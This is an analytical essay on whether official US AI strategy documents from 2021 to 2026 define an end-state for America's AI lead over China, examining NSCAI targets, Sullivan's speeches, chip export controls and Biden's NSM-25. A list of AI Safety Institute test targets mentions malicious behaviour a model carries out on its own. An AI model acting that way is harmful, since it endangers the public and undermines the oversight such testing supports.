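# End-states envisioned in official United States AI strategy documents

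## What counts as an end-state, and where to look for one

Since 2021 American officials have set out their strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in orders, memoranda, regulations, plans and speeches. The administrations of Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed about how far to regulate AI companies and how widely to require licences for the export of advanced chips, but they agreed that the United States must lead the world in AI, ahead chiefly of China. A lead here means how far one country's AI capability, computing power or adoption exceeds its nearest rival's. Officials said much less about what the country would do with such a lead, or whether it would end.

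An end-state is the condition of the world that a strategy aims to bring about and that would count as its completion. The idea comes from military planning. PolicyEd's *Think Before You Act* (2016), a short lesson for the general public, says leaders should have a "clearly defined political end state" before they send troops anywhere. One of its examples is the war to drive Iraq's forces out of Kuwait, where anyone could check whether the Iraqi troops had left. The American armed services also use the term in their shared planning doctrine, in which planners turn national guidance into activities aimed at "attaining the military end state", according to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*.

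### Ends and directions

Some goals are only directions, with no end point. "Maintain dominance" is an example. In official use, dominance means a lead so large that no rival can contest it, and a country that maintained it this year would have to maintain it again next year. "Lead" and "stay ahead" are also open-ended, whereas "win the race" implies a point at which the race is over.

Official documents mix goals that can be reached with conditions that must be maintained, sometimes in one phrase. In January 2025, an executive order by Trump made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as if the country already had it (Federal Register, 2025). In July, the web page for his administration's *AI Action Plan* said the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance". Trump wrote of a race again that November in the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal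 Register, 2025), but a June 2026 order again referred to "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). Officials have given no measure of dominance, so nobody can tell whether the country already has it. If dominance is the goal, the race has no finish, because the United States would have to maintain its dominance after achieving it.

A strategy can reasonably lack an end-state. Nobody expects a finance ministry to name the level of prosperity at which it will stop. But it is fair to ask for an end-state in AI strategy, because these documents describe a contest with opponents and officials ask others to make sacrifices for it. Chip makers lose sales, and foreign buyers wait for licences. A rival deciding whether to bargain would also want to know whether anything would satisfy Washington. Still, a missing end-state may be deliberate, and doesn't prove that nobody thought of one.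 Davis's *The End of End State* describes a standing quarrel in which political leaders embrace ambiguity to keep their flexibility, while military planners try to remove it through planning.

### Four questions and three grades

Four questions bring out whether a strategy document has an end-state, and what kind.

1. What counts as success? A usable answer names an event, a date or a measure that an outsider could check.
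2. What would the United States use the lead for? "Security" is an answer, but it fits almost any use. "To set the terms of a treaty" is a much better one.
3. What place do rivals and allies get? A rival may be someone to beat, to shut out or to bargain with. An ally may be a partner in writing rules, or a customer.
4. When, or on what condition, would the lead end?

A strategy document can state its purpose, name its friends and set a measure of progress, all at length, and still have no end-state. The main test is whether it describes a point of completion.

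Each answer gets one of three grades. An answer is *stated* if a reader can quote the words that give it. It is *implied* if no sentence gives it but a specific provision makes sense only under that answer. Otherwise it is *absent*. The general mood of a text doesn't count as implication, and if two incompatible answers fit a provision equally well, the grade is *absent*.

Trump's policy sentence of January 2025 is an easy case because he stated the purposes of dominance, though broadly, as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The sentence gives no date or condition for an end. In a November 2026 press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, committed the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" (BIS 2026). BIS did not call worldwide adoption the goal of the whole strategy,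 but the commitment implies a kind of success that officials would measure by the number of foreign users.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is a harder case. In it, Trump promised in June 2026 "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". "No end" seems a fair reading of the implied answer on ending, since a planner with an exit in mind would be unlikely to choose "enduring". One could also grade the answer as absent, because he named no condition.

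### The possible answers

Five answers cover most of what a government in the lead might want.

- The United States keeps its lead without limit. Success means being ahead, next year as much as this year, and nothing completes it.
- It trades the lead for an agreement. Washington accepts limits on its own AI, or relaxes its controls on a rival, in return for limits that the rival accepts and inspectors can check. A document with this end would have to treat the rival as a bargaining partner and give some idea of what the United States would give up.
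- The lead buys time to make AI safe. The country in front slows down while researchers learn to control the systems, and its margin keeps a less careful competitor from overtaking it meanwhile. Officials would need an estimate of the lead in months, and a test for when the systems are safe enough.
- The world comes to rely on American products. Other countries run their economies on American chips, models and software. Officials can count market share, but someone has to choose the number that counts as winning, and a share once won can be lost.
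- The United States leads an order of shared rules. Governments agree on standards and on who enforces them, with Washington holding the pen. The rules then do part of the work that the lead did before.

Some of these end-states go together. On the *AI Action Plan* web page, the administration linked sales to rule-making, claiming that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". Others conflict. A government that intends to keep its lead permanently has nothing to bargain with. One that slows down for safety uses up the lead it wants to protect, so it has to decide beforehand how much of that lead it can give up. Selling widely is awkward for a government that also wants to keep its best technology from rivals, which is why the same BIS release paired global adoption with guarding "sensitive technologies".

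### What each kind of document can bind

An executive order is a directive in which the president requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action (Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*). The government numbers these orders and prints them in the Federal Register, its official journal. They bind officials and often affect private companies only indirectly. For example, Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises clients that the White House's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, changes no statute, puts no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty.

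A national security memorandum works in much the same way, but it covers defence and intelligence, and the president addresses it to named heads of departments and agencies. Trump sent NSPM-11 to fifteen officials. He closed it with a clause stating that it creates no right enforceable in court, so an outsider could not sue the government for straying from the memorandum's goals.

Regulations reach further because companies must obey them. They are also harder to remove, as the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 shows. Biden's Commerce Department issued it in his last days in office as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect first and opens to public comment afterwards. It required licences for exports of advanced chips and of the weights (the trained numerical values) of the most advanced AI models. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce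 the rule and would rescind it. A year later, lawyers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had taken none of the steps that a rescission requires and that the rule was still legally in effect. They also held that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

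Commerce formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in a new interim final rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the department kept some parts, including one licence exception for chip manufacturing. For the previous eighteen months, companies had been legally bound by a rule that no official would apply.

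An action plan has no legal force. It lists what an administration wants its agencies to do, but the agencies need orders, rules or money to do it. Trump commissioned the Action Plan in his January 2025 order, with a deadline of 180 days, and on the day it came out he signed three executive orders that put parts of it into effect. A 1986 law requires the president to send Congress a national security strategy. The strategy sets priorities, and military planners start from it. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* describes joint planning as a way of giving the president options for achieving the strategy's objectives. No court would enforce a national security strategy, a speech or the report of an advisory commission.

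A voluntary accord is the least binding kind of document, because a company can break its promises without breaking a law. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies and Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised safety policies, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Arnold & Porter warns, however, that such commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, and that this may affect firms that never signed.

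### What a successor can undo, and what the public cannot read

A new president can revoke an earlier president's executive orders and memoranda by signing another. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) describes this as revoking his predecessor's attempt "to paralyze this industry". Plans and strategies lapse even more easily, since a successor can ignore them. Changing a rule requires a new rulemaking, although an administration can stop enforcing one in a day. Only Congress can change a statute.

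A president must act to revoke a predecessor's policy, and may take a long time to do so. Biden signed his national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Trump rescinded it in NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months after he took office. The White House called NSM-25 "an outdated document" in the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Policy can also change within one presidency. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads Trump's two directives of June 2026 as a move towards caution after a period in which technology firms operated fairly freely.

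Most end-states would take longer than one presidency to reach, but a president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum. Trump promised an enduring advantage in a memorandum, so the next president can cancel that promise. A memorandum promising to give up the lead one day would not bind a successor either. A promise that other countries could rely on would need a statute or a treaty.

The grade "absent" means only absent from the public text, because a directive can also have a classified annex, which only people with a security clearance may read. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered one within 90 days to cover "sensitive national security issues". It could contain a target for the size of the lead, or a condition for giving it up.

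The annex probably matters more for some questions than others. Officials have good reason to hide a numerical target. They have less reason to hide an offer to a rival or a promise to allies, because neither does much good unless the recipient hears of it, though diplomats can deliver an offer privately.

### The documents, 2021 to 2026

A search of these documents should cover both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". Since the order of 29 September 2026, officials have had to write the second term where they used to write the first, and for now the two have the same legal meaning. Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns that a later document with no mention of AI may just be using the new term. Commentary has also applied the term to older policy. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), for example,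 describes the diffusion rule's control on AI model weights as a control on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights". Elsewhere the phrase usually means AI far beyond human ability, but a sentence about leading the world in super intelligence in an official text from late 2026 does not necessarily refer to AI of that kind.

The right-hand column gives each document's standing at the start of December 2026.

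| Date | Document | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | Final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | Advice; never binding |
| September 2022 | Speech on technology competition by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser | Never binding |
| October 2022 | First broad export controls on advanced chips for China | In force, with many later changes |
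| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| 24 October 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| 15 January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Commerce rescinded most of it in November 2026 |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to AI leadership | In force |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Current policy; no legal force |
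| 23 July 2025 | Executive order on exporting the American AI technology stack (chips, models and software sold together) | In force |
| 24 November 2025 | Executive Order 14363, on the Genesis Mission for AI in science | In force |
| Late 2025 | National Security Strategy | Current policy; no legal force |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, on a national policy framework for AI | In force |
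| January 2026 | AI strategy of the Department of War | Binds the department until its secretary changes it |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security | In force |
| 5 June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | In force |
| 29 September 2026 | Executive Order 14434, on the term "super intelligence" | In force |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary; six companies signed |
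| 19 November 2026 | Interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips | In force; open to comment until 19 January 2027 |

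## How large a lead: the targets set in 2021 and 2022

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise the government on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In March 2021, NSCAI's *Final Report* recommended that the United States "stay at least two generations ahead of China" in state-of-the-art microelectronics.

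A generation is one step in chip manufacturing that packs more transistors into the same area. The leading makers have usually taken two or three years per generation, so two generations would be roughly four to six years of progress at their pace.

### Why two generations

The commission worried most about where chips were made. American firms designed many of the best ones, but the country was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" to make them. At the launch of the report, Work said the United States already had a two-generation lead in advanced hardware. He added, in remarks that the consultancy WestExec reproduced, that if China absorbed Taiwan, 110 miles away, the United States might fall two generations behind. On his account, the United States had already reached the target but could lose its lead without any improvement in Chinese engineering. The commission therefore paired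 the target with money for several sources of cutting-edge chip production on American soil.

The executive summary explains why a lead matters but not why the number should be two. The commissioners thought China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade, and that the American armed forces could lose their technical advantage in the same period if they were slow to adopt AI. They also believed that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages".

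In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". The moon race ended with a landing, but the commission named no equivalent endpoint for AI, even though it titled half of its report "Winning the Technology Competition". It did set dated targets: the armed forces were to be ready for AI by 2025, and the government was to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026. Anyone can check whether these targets were met, but they measure only American effort, so the country could meet them all and still fall behind.

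### What the commission would negotiate

The commission also wanted to talk to China and Russia. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, chapter 4 of its report, opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons, for three main reasons. Governments had not agreed on what such a weapon is. No country could verify that another was complying, because inspectors would need to read the code inside weapons at short notice. And the commissioners expected that Russian and Chinese promises would be empty and that a ban would therefore mostly restrain countries that obey international law.

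The second objection is practical, and the commissioners proposed research to overcome it. For example, weapons might keep unforgeable records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected cheating. The chapter left open the possibility of regulating specific technologies once an agreement "could be verifiable".

Some of its other proposals did not have to wait for verification:

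- The United States would affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and would press Russia and China to say the same.
- It would discuss with both countries how AI might cause a crisis to escalate. China had resisted a formal security dialogue for nearly a decade, but the commissioners saw signs of new interest.
- The three countries could work out rules for how autonomous military systems behave near one another, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.
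- The United States might share technical safeguards with its rivals. As a precedent, the chapter recalled that Washington gave the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon.

NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) proposed a separate dialogue with China on civilian technology, covering matters such as climate change, public health and data sharing. Cooperation would take place "from a position of strength", so the commission expected the American lead to help in negotiations, but it did not propose to negotiate over the lead itself. None of these talks involved an American offer to slow down or relax export controls. They were meant to make the competition less dangerous while it continued.

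### Sullivan drops the number

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set a different target on 16 September 2022 in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that earlier export policy had used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead", but that the government now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He did not mention the commission's target, but his new formula replaced both it and the earlier policy.

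The change applied to "certain technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips". AI needs both logic chips, which do the calculations, and memory chips, which hold the data. Sullivan's reason was that these technologies are foundational, meaning that progress in them feeds progress in many other fields.

The two targets differ in kind as well as in size. "At least two generations" is a minimum, so officials can compare the best chips on each side and say whether the United States meets it. If the country were three generations ahead, it could sell the extra generation or offer it in a negotiation. If China and the United States each advanced by a generation, a lead that met the target would still meet it. The target has no end date, but it does define a sufficient lead.

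A target of "as large as possible" sets no level at which the lead is large enough. Any lead might have been larger, so under this target the United States never has a spare generation of technology to sell or trade. Chinese progress always counts against the target, even when American progress matches it.

The word "possible" can fairly be read as setting a limit, so that the government would stop tightening export controls once the next restriction did more harm than good. The controls reduce American firms' sales and annoy allies, and Sullivan promised to consult industry and to fit the measures to national security concerns. On this reading, the stopping point depends on how much harm the controls do, but Sullivan gave no way to weigh that harm against a larger lead.

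### The controls of 7 October 2022

Three weeks after the speech, BIS put the new approach into a regulation that required a licence to send China any chip that met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both.

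The rule also covered the machines that make chips. Exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese factories producing any of these:

- logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre class or more advanced
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less
- flash storage with 128 layers or more

Where a Chinese company owned the factory, BIS would normally refuse. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories in person.

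Under a sliding scale, BIS would have raised the thresholds as American chips improved. The October rule instead set fixed thresholds. If BIS left them unchanged, each new generation of American chips would widen the gap between what American firms could buy and what Chinese firms could legally import. The limits on machines were meant to stop China from closing that gap with its own chips. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* had already recommended something similar, arguing that export controls should "slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries" in sensitive technologies. It also warned that excessive controls could stifle innovation and hurt American competitiveness.

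The fixed thresholds were easy to design around. Nvidia soon sold China a version of the A100 with a slower link to other chips, and BIS rewrote the thresholds in October 2023. Officials tightened the controls again in 2025, when the diffusion rule placed caps on many other countries, and later loosened them by permitting some sales to China.

The United States adopted the October controls alone, although Sullivan had said that many American efforts abroad were "in lockstep" with allies. The Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make some of the essential machines, followed with their own controls in 2023. The commission had wanted the three governments to align their licensing.

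### What the lead was for

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, from July 2021, Sullivan (2021) described his fear that strategic competitors would dominate the supply chains for critical technology and use that position to coerce others, and that their software and hardware would give them access to sensitive data. He wanted technology to "work for, not against, our democracies and our security". The 2022 speech repeated this purpose and added the goals of prosperity, new military and intelligence capabilities, and stopping competitors from using American technology "against us or their own people".

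Sullivan also described a more aggressive use for the lead than staying safe. He said the export controls that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia that year had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that such controls could be a "strategic asset", imposing costs on adversaries and over time weakening their forces on the battlefield. He did not say what an adversary would have to do for the costs to stop.

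The table gives the answers to the four questions.

| Question | The commission, March 2021 | Sullivan, September 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as success? | Stated for chips: at least two generations ahead of China. Absent for AI as a whole | Absent: a direction without an amount |
| What is the lead for? | Stated, broadly: security, prosperity, democracy, and science that benefits everyone | Stated, broadly: technology that serves democracies, and costs for adversaries |
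| What place do others get? | Stated: China is a competitor to outpace and to talk to; allies help write standards | Stated: competitors are to be held back; allies share in controls and rules |
| When would the lead end? | Absent | Absent |

The first grade for Sullivan is debatable because his words on the size of the lead are easy to quote, but an outsider could not use them to check whether the government had succeeded. The commission's answer for AI as a whole has the same defect. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* defined the goal of a national technology strategy as "long-term, overall U.S. leadership in technology" but gave no way to measure it.

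The only time horizon Sullivan gave was that a few families of technology would matter most "over the coming decade". He did not say that the lead could lapse afterwards. The commission came slightly closer to describing an end point. It wrote in its weapons chapter that effective verification would probably be necessary for "future legally binding restrictions on AI capabilities". The commissioners could therefore at least imagine such limits, but they did not say that the United States should use its lead to obtain them.

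### Measuring the lead

In 2021 the commission reported that the leading indexes generally placed the United States ahead of China in AI, but that the gap was closing quickly. The size of the lead depends on the measure used.

The commission measured the lead in chip generations, which describe what a country's factories can make. They are a weaker measure of what its AI developers can use, because developers can also buy foreign chips, smuggle them, or rent time on them in another country. A country two generations behind in chip manufacturing can therefore be much closer in AI.

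Comparing the best American model with the best Chinese one measures the lead more directly. Scores on the same test show which model is better at that test, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. Five points may be a lot on one test and very little on another, and strong models get similar scores once a test becomes too easy for them. The comparison also leaves out any model that its developer has not released.

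A gap in months is easier to understand. Researchers count the months between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. This method can measure only past gaps, because a Chinese model must already have matched the score, and a delayed release on either side changes the result.

Some measurements compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, which stay on the developer's computers. The open models' lag is only a rough guide to China's. Chinese firms publish many of the strongest open models, but American firms publish open models too, and Chinese firms may have better models that they have not released. An open model also helps users in a rival country as much as users at home.

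Tests on particular tasks, such as breaking into computer networks, are closer to what security officials care about. A model that trails on general tests might do well on these, or the reverse. The results depend heavily on which tools the model is given and how many attempts it is allowed. A gap between models on cyber tasks is weak evidence of a similar gap in other areas, such as biology.

None of these measures shows how widely armies and companies use AI, although the commission thought the United States could lose its military advantage through slow adoption alone.

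If the best estimate were that China trails by six months, officials with a target that set a minimum lead could check whether six months met it. Sullivan's target would require them to try for a larger lead, and it would still do so if the estimate were eighteen months.

The practical value of a six-month lead also grows or shrinks with the pace of AI progress. If a capability doubles every four months, a rival six months behind has a little over a third of the leader's level. If it doubles once a year, the rival has about 70 per cent.

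A lot also depends on whether the commissioners were right about first-mover advantages. If advances in AI build on themselves, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could recover. If followers can copy published methods or steal model weights, the same lead might disappear within a year. Officials need to answer that question if they want to use a lead to make time for safety work, rather than only make it as large as possible. A six-month lead allows at most about six months of slowing down before the rival catches up, and less if the rival speeds up.

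## The 2024 national security memorandum on AI

In 2022 Sullivan asked for the largest possible lead but described its use only broadly. The Biden administration had a chance to be more specific in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. Biden had ordered the memorandum in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and he signed it on 24 October 2024. It runs to 21 pages in the official print and has a classified annex. Biden addressed it to 26 officials, including the ambassador to the United Nations, whom the White House left off the list of recipients when Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

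NSM-25 was based on the premise that progress in the most advanced AI would soon matter a great deal for security and foreign policy, according to the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024). The memorandum therefore deals mostly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time.

### Three objectives

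Biden's memorandum set three objectives. The United States must lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". It must use powerful AI, with safeguards, for national security. And it must keep building an international framework for governing AI with allies and partners.

To keep the US lead in AI development, Biden mostly told agencies to secure what AI companies need. He ordered three departments to use all their legal powers to bring foreign AI experts into the country quickly, and the White House chief of staff's office to help speed up permits for data centres and their power supply. He told intelligence agencies to look for foreign threats to AI companies and for weak points in the chip supply. He also made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for companies willing to have their models tested.

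The memorandum required defence and intelligence agencies to review how they hire specialists and buy software, so that they could put AI to use. Officials blamed some of the delay in adopting AI on unclear rules. One said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024) that agencies experiment less when they don't know what the law and policy allow. On the same day as the memorandum, officials published a companion framework that listed forbidden uses of AI and uses that needed extra safeguards.

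Paul Scharre argued for faster adoption in *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, he wrote, and the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind private companies in adopting AI, the lead "doesn't amount to much". On those figures, American forces would be using AI at least three years older than the best Chinese systems. Chinese forces presumably adopt slowly too, so the military gap could be smaller or could favour the United States. Biden gave no figure for either delay.

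Biden assigned the least work to the objective on international governance. Only one of the memorandum's roughly thirty deadlines is in section 5, which covers that objective.

### How Biden would measure success

NSM-25 defines success only in section 2(c), on international governance. Biden wrote there that the country should judge its success "not only by the preeminence" of its technology. It also had to show "leadership in developing effective global norms" and take part in "institutions rooted in international law, human rights, civil rights, and democratic values".

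The memorandum is the closest Biden came to an end-state. Preeminence is as open-ended as dominance, but effective global norms would be a condition of the world, and outsiders could check which governments had accepted which rules and whether they kept them. The norms could hardly be global without China, so success would also depend partly on Chinese consent, whereas the United States could in principle have met the chip targets of 2021 and 2022 alone.

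But Biden proposed to measure American leadership in *developing* the norms, and a country can lead a negotiation that fails. He didn't say which norms he meant or how many governments would have to follow them. The words "not only" also keep preeminence as a requirement, so the United States would have to stay ahead even if the norms were excellent. Of the five possible end-states, section 2(c) comes closest to an American-led order of shared rules, combined with a permanent American lead.

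The two measures can also conflict. In the CNAS commentary, Geoffrey Gertz welcomed the commitment in section 2(c) but noted that recent American limits on chip imports had alarmed several countries. Their governments feared that the United States alone would decide who gets advanced AI, and some were pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning systems that depend less on American technology. If Gertz was right, restrictions meant to protect American preeminence were making other governments less willing to accept American rules.

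### The weapons treaties as a precedent

Biden opened section 5 by recalling the American role in "nonproliferation regimes for biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons" and in the governance of the internet, which governments share with companies, engineers and civil society groups. He wrote that AI would likewise need "new global norms and coordination mechanisms", which the United States had to help create.

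This is the most suggestive passage in the memorandum, because the weapons treaties describe how a competition might end, although they describe different endings.

- The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their weapons for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. In exchange they got a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a commitment to negotiate towards disarmament.
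- The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires every member to give up its weapons under inspection. The United States finished destroying its own declared stockpile in 2023.
- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans the weapons for everyone, but it has no inspectors.
- Internet governance puts no limit on any country's capabilities.

Under the nuclear model, the leading countries would keep the most powerful AI but promise to negotiate giving it up one day, and other countries would accept limits in return for civilian benefits. Under the chemical model, the United States would give up some kinds of AI. The internet model would not affect the US lead. Biden didn't choose between these models, so citing them as precedents doesn't imply that the lead would end.

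Biden's memorandum also did not address inspection, which the nuclear and chemical treaties rely on. The 2021 commission had objected that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons and proposed research on the problem. Biden ordered a good deal of research on AI safety and security, but none of it in the public text concerned verifying an international agreement.

Biden did make it policy to "advance international agreements". Their stated purposes were to make AI safer worldwide, promote democratic values, prevent misuse in national security and spread the benefits fairly. A government could sign an agreement on all of these without accepting any limit on how powerful its AI became. The commission had gone a little further by imagining legally binding restrictions on AI capabilities.

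### A strategy due after Biden left

The only order in section 5 with a deadline gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for advancing international norms on AI, working with several other departments, the US mission to the UN and the government's foreign aid agency. The strategy had to cover relations with allies and work in bodies such as the UN and the G7 group of large democracies, and include "guidance on engaging with competitors".

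These five words are the closest thing in the memorandum to a policy on dealing with China, and Biden didn't say what the engagement was for. The aim might have been to seek agreed limits or prevent accidents between armed forces, or the phrase might have been little more than advice on handling Chinese diplomats at the UN. In the CNAS commentary, Bill Drexel read it as touching on one of the trickier issues in AI diplomacy, what to do about China. He added that the existing talks between the two countries had so far led to no tangible action.

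The deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office. Vivek Chilukuri had warned in the same commentary that any deadline after 20 January would depend on whether the next administration took up the work. Biden's instruction to write the strategy was formally still in force, since Trump did not rescind NSM-25 until the following year. But Biden had told the State Department to make its norms as consistent as possible with his October 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day, so a strategy that followed Biden's instructions would have been out of date when it was due.

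It is unclear whether the State Department ever wrote its strategy. Biden required officials to publish the companion framework on the government's own use of AI, but not the strategy, so a finished version could have stayed inside the government.

### What the lead was for

In section 3(a), Biden listed three benefits of AI leadership for the United States: applications that help with security missions, economic growth, and "avoiding strategic surprise". He also listed three benefits for the world. A leading United States would enable "like-minded entities" to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents together, stop the "unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism" (governments' use of technology to watch and control their people), and prioritize vital research.

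Most of these uses have no natural end. A government can always be surprised, and an economy can always grow further. Preventing the unchecked spread of authoritarian technology is a policy of containment, which a government could claim to be carrying out for decades.

Reducing accidents comes closer to being a goal that could be completed, because researchers might one day learn to make the systems reliably safe. But Biden proposed to pursue it with like-minded partners, which presumably excludes China, where a serious accident outside the American sphere is most likely. He also treated safety as a way to keep the lead. In section 3.3 he called testing essential to realising the benefits of AI and to "preserving United States AI leadership".

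Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, made the same argument at the National Defense University in Washington on the day the memorandum was released. "Ensuring security and trustworthiness will actually enable us to move faster", he said, citing the early railways, where safety standards gave people the confidence to run trains at higher speeds. The argument is plausible for government offices that hesitate to adopt new software, but it does not cover a model that is too dangerous to release, where safety would require delay.

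The testing orders show how Biden's officials would have handled such a model. The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers would look for several dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with making biological or chemical weapons
- malicious behaviour that a model carries out on its own
- the ability to automate the building of other dangerous models

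If the AI Safety Institute found that a model could seriously harm the public, it would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations, but it had no power to delay a release. NSM-25 includes no estimate of how many months of its lead the country could give up, and no test for when a system was safe enough. It therefore does not include using the lead to gain time for safety as an end-state, although it contains more about safety testing than any earlier strategy in this series.

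### What the public text leaves out

Biden wrote that the United States should "preserve and expand" its advantages, "retain its lead in AI" and "maintain a lead in foundational capabilities". He did not repeat the commission's goal of a two-generation lead or Sullivan's demand for as large a lead as possible. "Expand" is closer to Sullivan's position, but a constant gap would be enough to "maintain" a lead.

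Biden gave the director of the National Economic Council, a White House office, 180 days to arrange an assessment of the private AI industry's advantage over foreign competitors. It could cover chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power, electricity, and the large companies able to build frontier models. Officials could have used the result as a baseline for measuring that advantage, but Biden set no level it had to reach. Chilukuri welcomed the order and thought it reflected a broader weakness, that the country had no standing capability for comparing its technology with that of rivals and often found out too late that it was behind.

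The memorandum contains no date or condition for ending the lead. Biden warned in section 1 that "ceding" the technological edge would harm national security and erode safety, human rights and democratic norms worldwide. On a strict reading, trading away any part of the lead is a loss. But "ceding" could also mean falling behind through neglect, which is what the rest of that paragraph in the memorandum is about.

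The longest period Biden set in the memorandum was for reporting. Seven agencies had to report to the president within 270 days, and then every year for at least five years, on what they had done and what they planned next. A new group of chief AI officers from the security agencies had to report yearly for just as long on making their systems work together. The reports would have covered the government's own activity, and they did not have to compare it with any rival's. Trump rescinded the memorandum before the second round was due, so only the first report in each series reached its deadline.

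The public text does not name China. Biden wrote of "strategic competitors", "foreign states" and "adversaries", though one of his officials spoke on the press call of "our rivals, such as China". The general terms also cover Russia, and they may have been a courtesy to China while its government and Washington were talking. Because the memorandum uses only these terms, it sets no conditions under which China in particular could improve its position.

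The public text also omits the phrase "export controls", although the controls on chips were the administration's main tool for slowing China. When a reporter on the call asked whether they were part of the memorandum, an official replied that, at a high level, it emphasised the importance of maintaining them. The public text has only general language about protecting American technology from theft and transfer, so the official may have been referring to the classified annex or may have overstated what the memorandum says. The annex "primarily addresses adversary threats", according to the White House transcript. It could well name China and set targets for holding it back.

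### Sullivan's speech and the talks with China

In his speech, Sullivan said that American companies had given the country "a real national security lead, a lead that we want to extend". He warned that the lead was not guaranteed and closed with a promise to "win the competition for the 21st century". He did not say what would count as winning. The phrase could mean a contest that lasts until 2100 or the main contest of the age.

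Sullivan gave one good reason for not putting a number on the lead. Some experts had told him that AI capabilities would grow exponentially within the decade, and others that progress had reached a plateau or soon would, so he said the government had to be ready for the whole range. The value of a given lead depends on the pace of progress, so any figure might quickly have looked wrong. This uncertainty is a weaker excuse for having no conditions, because a government can say what behaviour by a rival would lead it to relax its controls without knowing how fast AI will improve.

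In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that early Cold War strategy papers directly inspired the drafting of NSM-25. They cited NSC-68, the 1950 paper that called for a huge military build-up against the Soviet Union, but cautioned that the comparison is imperfect because Biden was not proposing an arms build-up. NSC-68 also had a distant end-state. Its drafters wanted the pressure to continue until the Soviet government changed at least enough to follow generally accepted international standards. NSM-25 has no equivalent passage about China.

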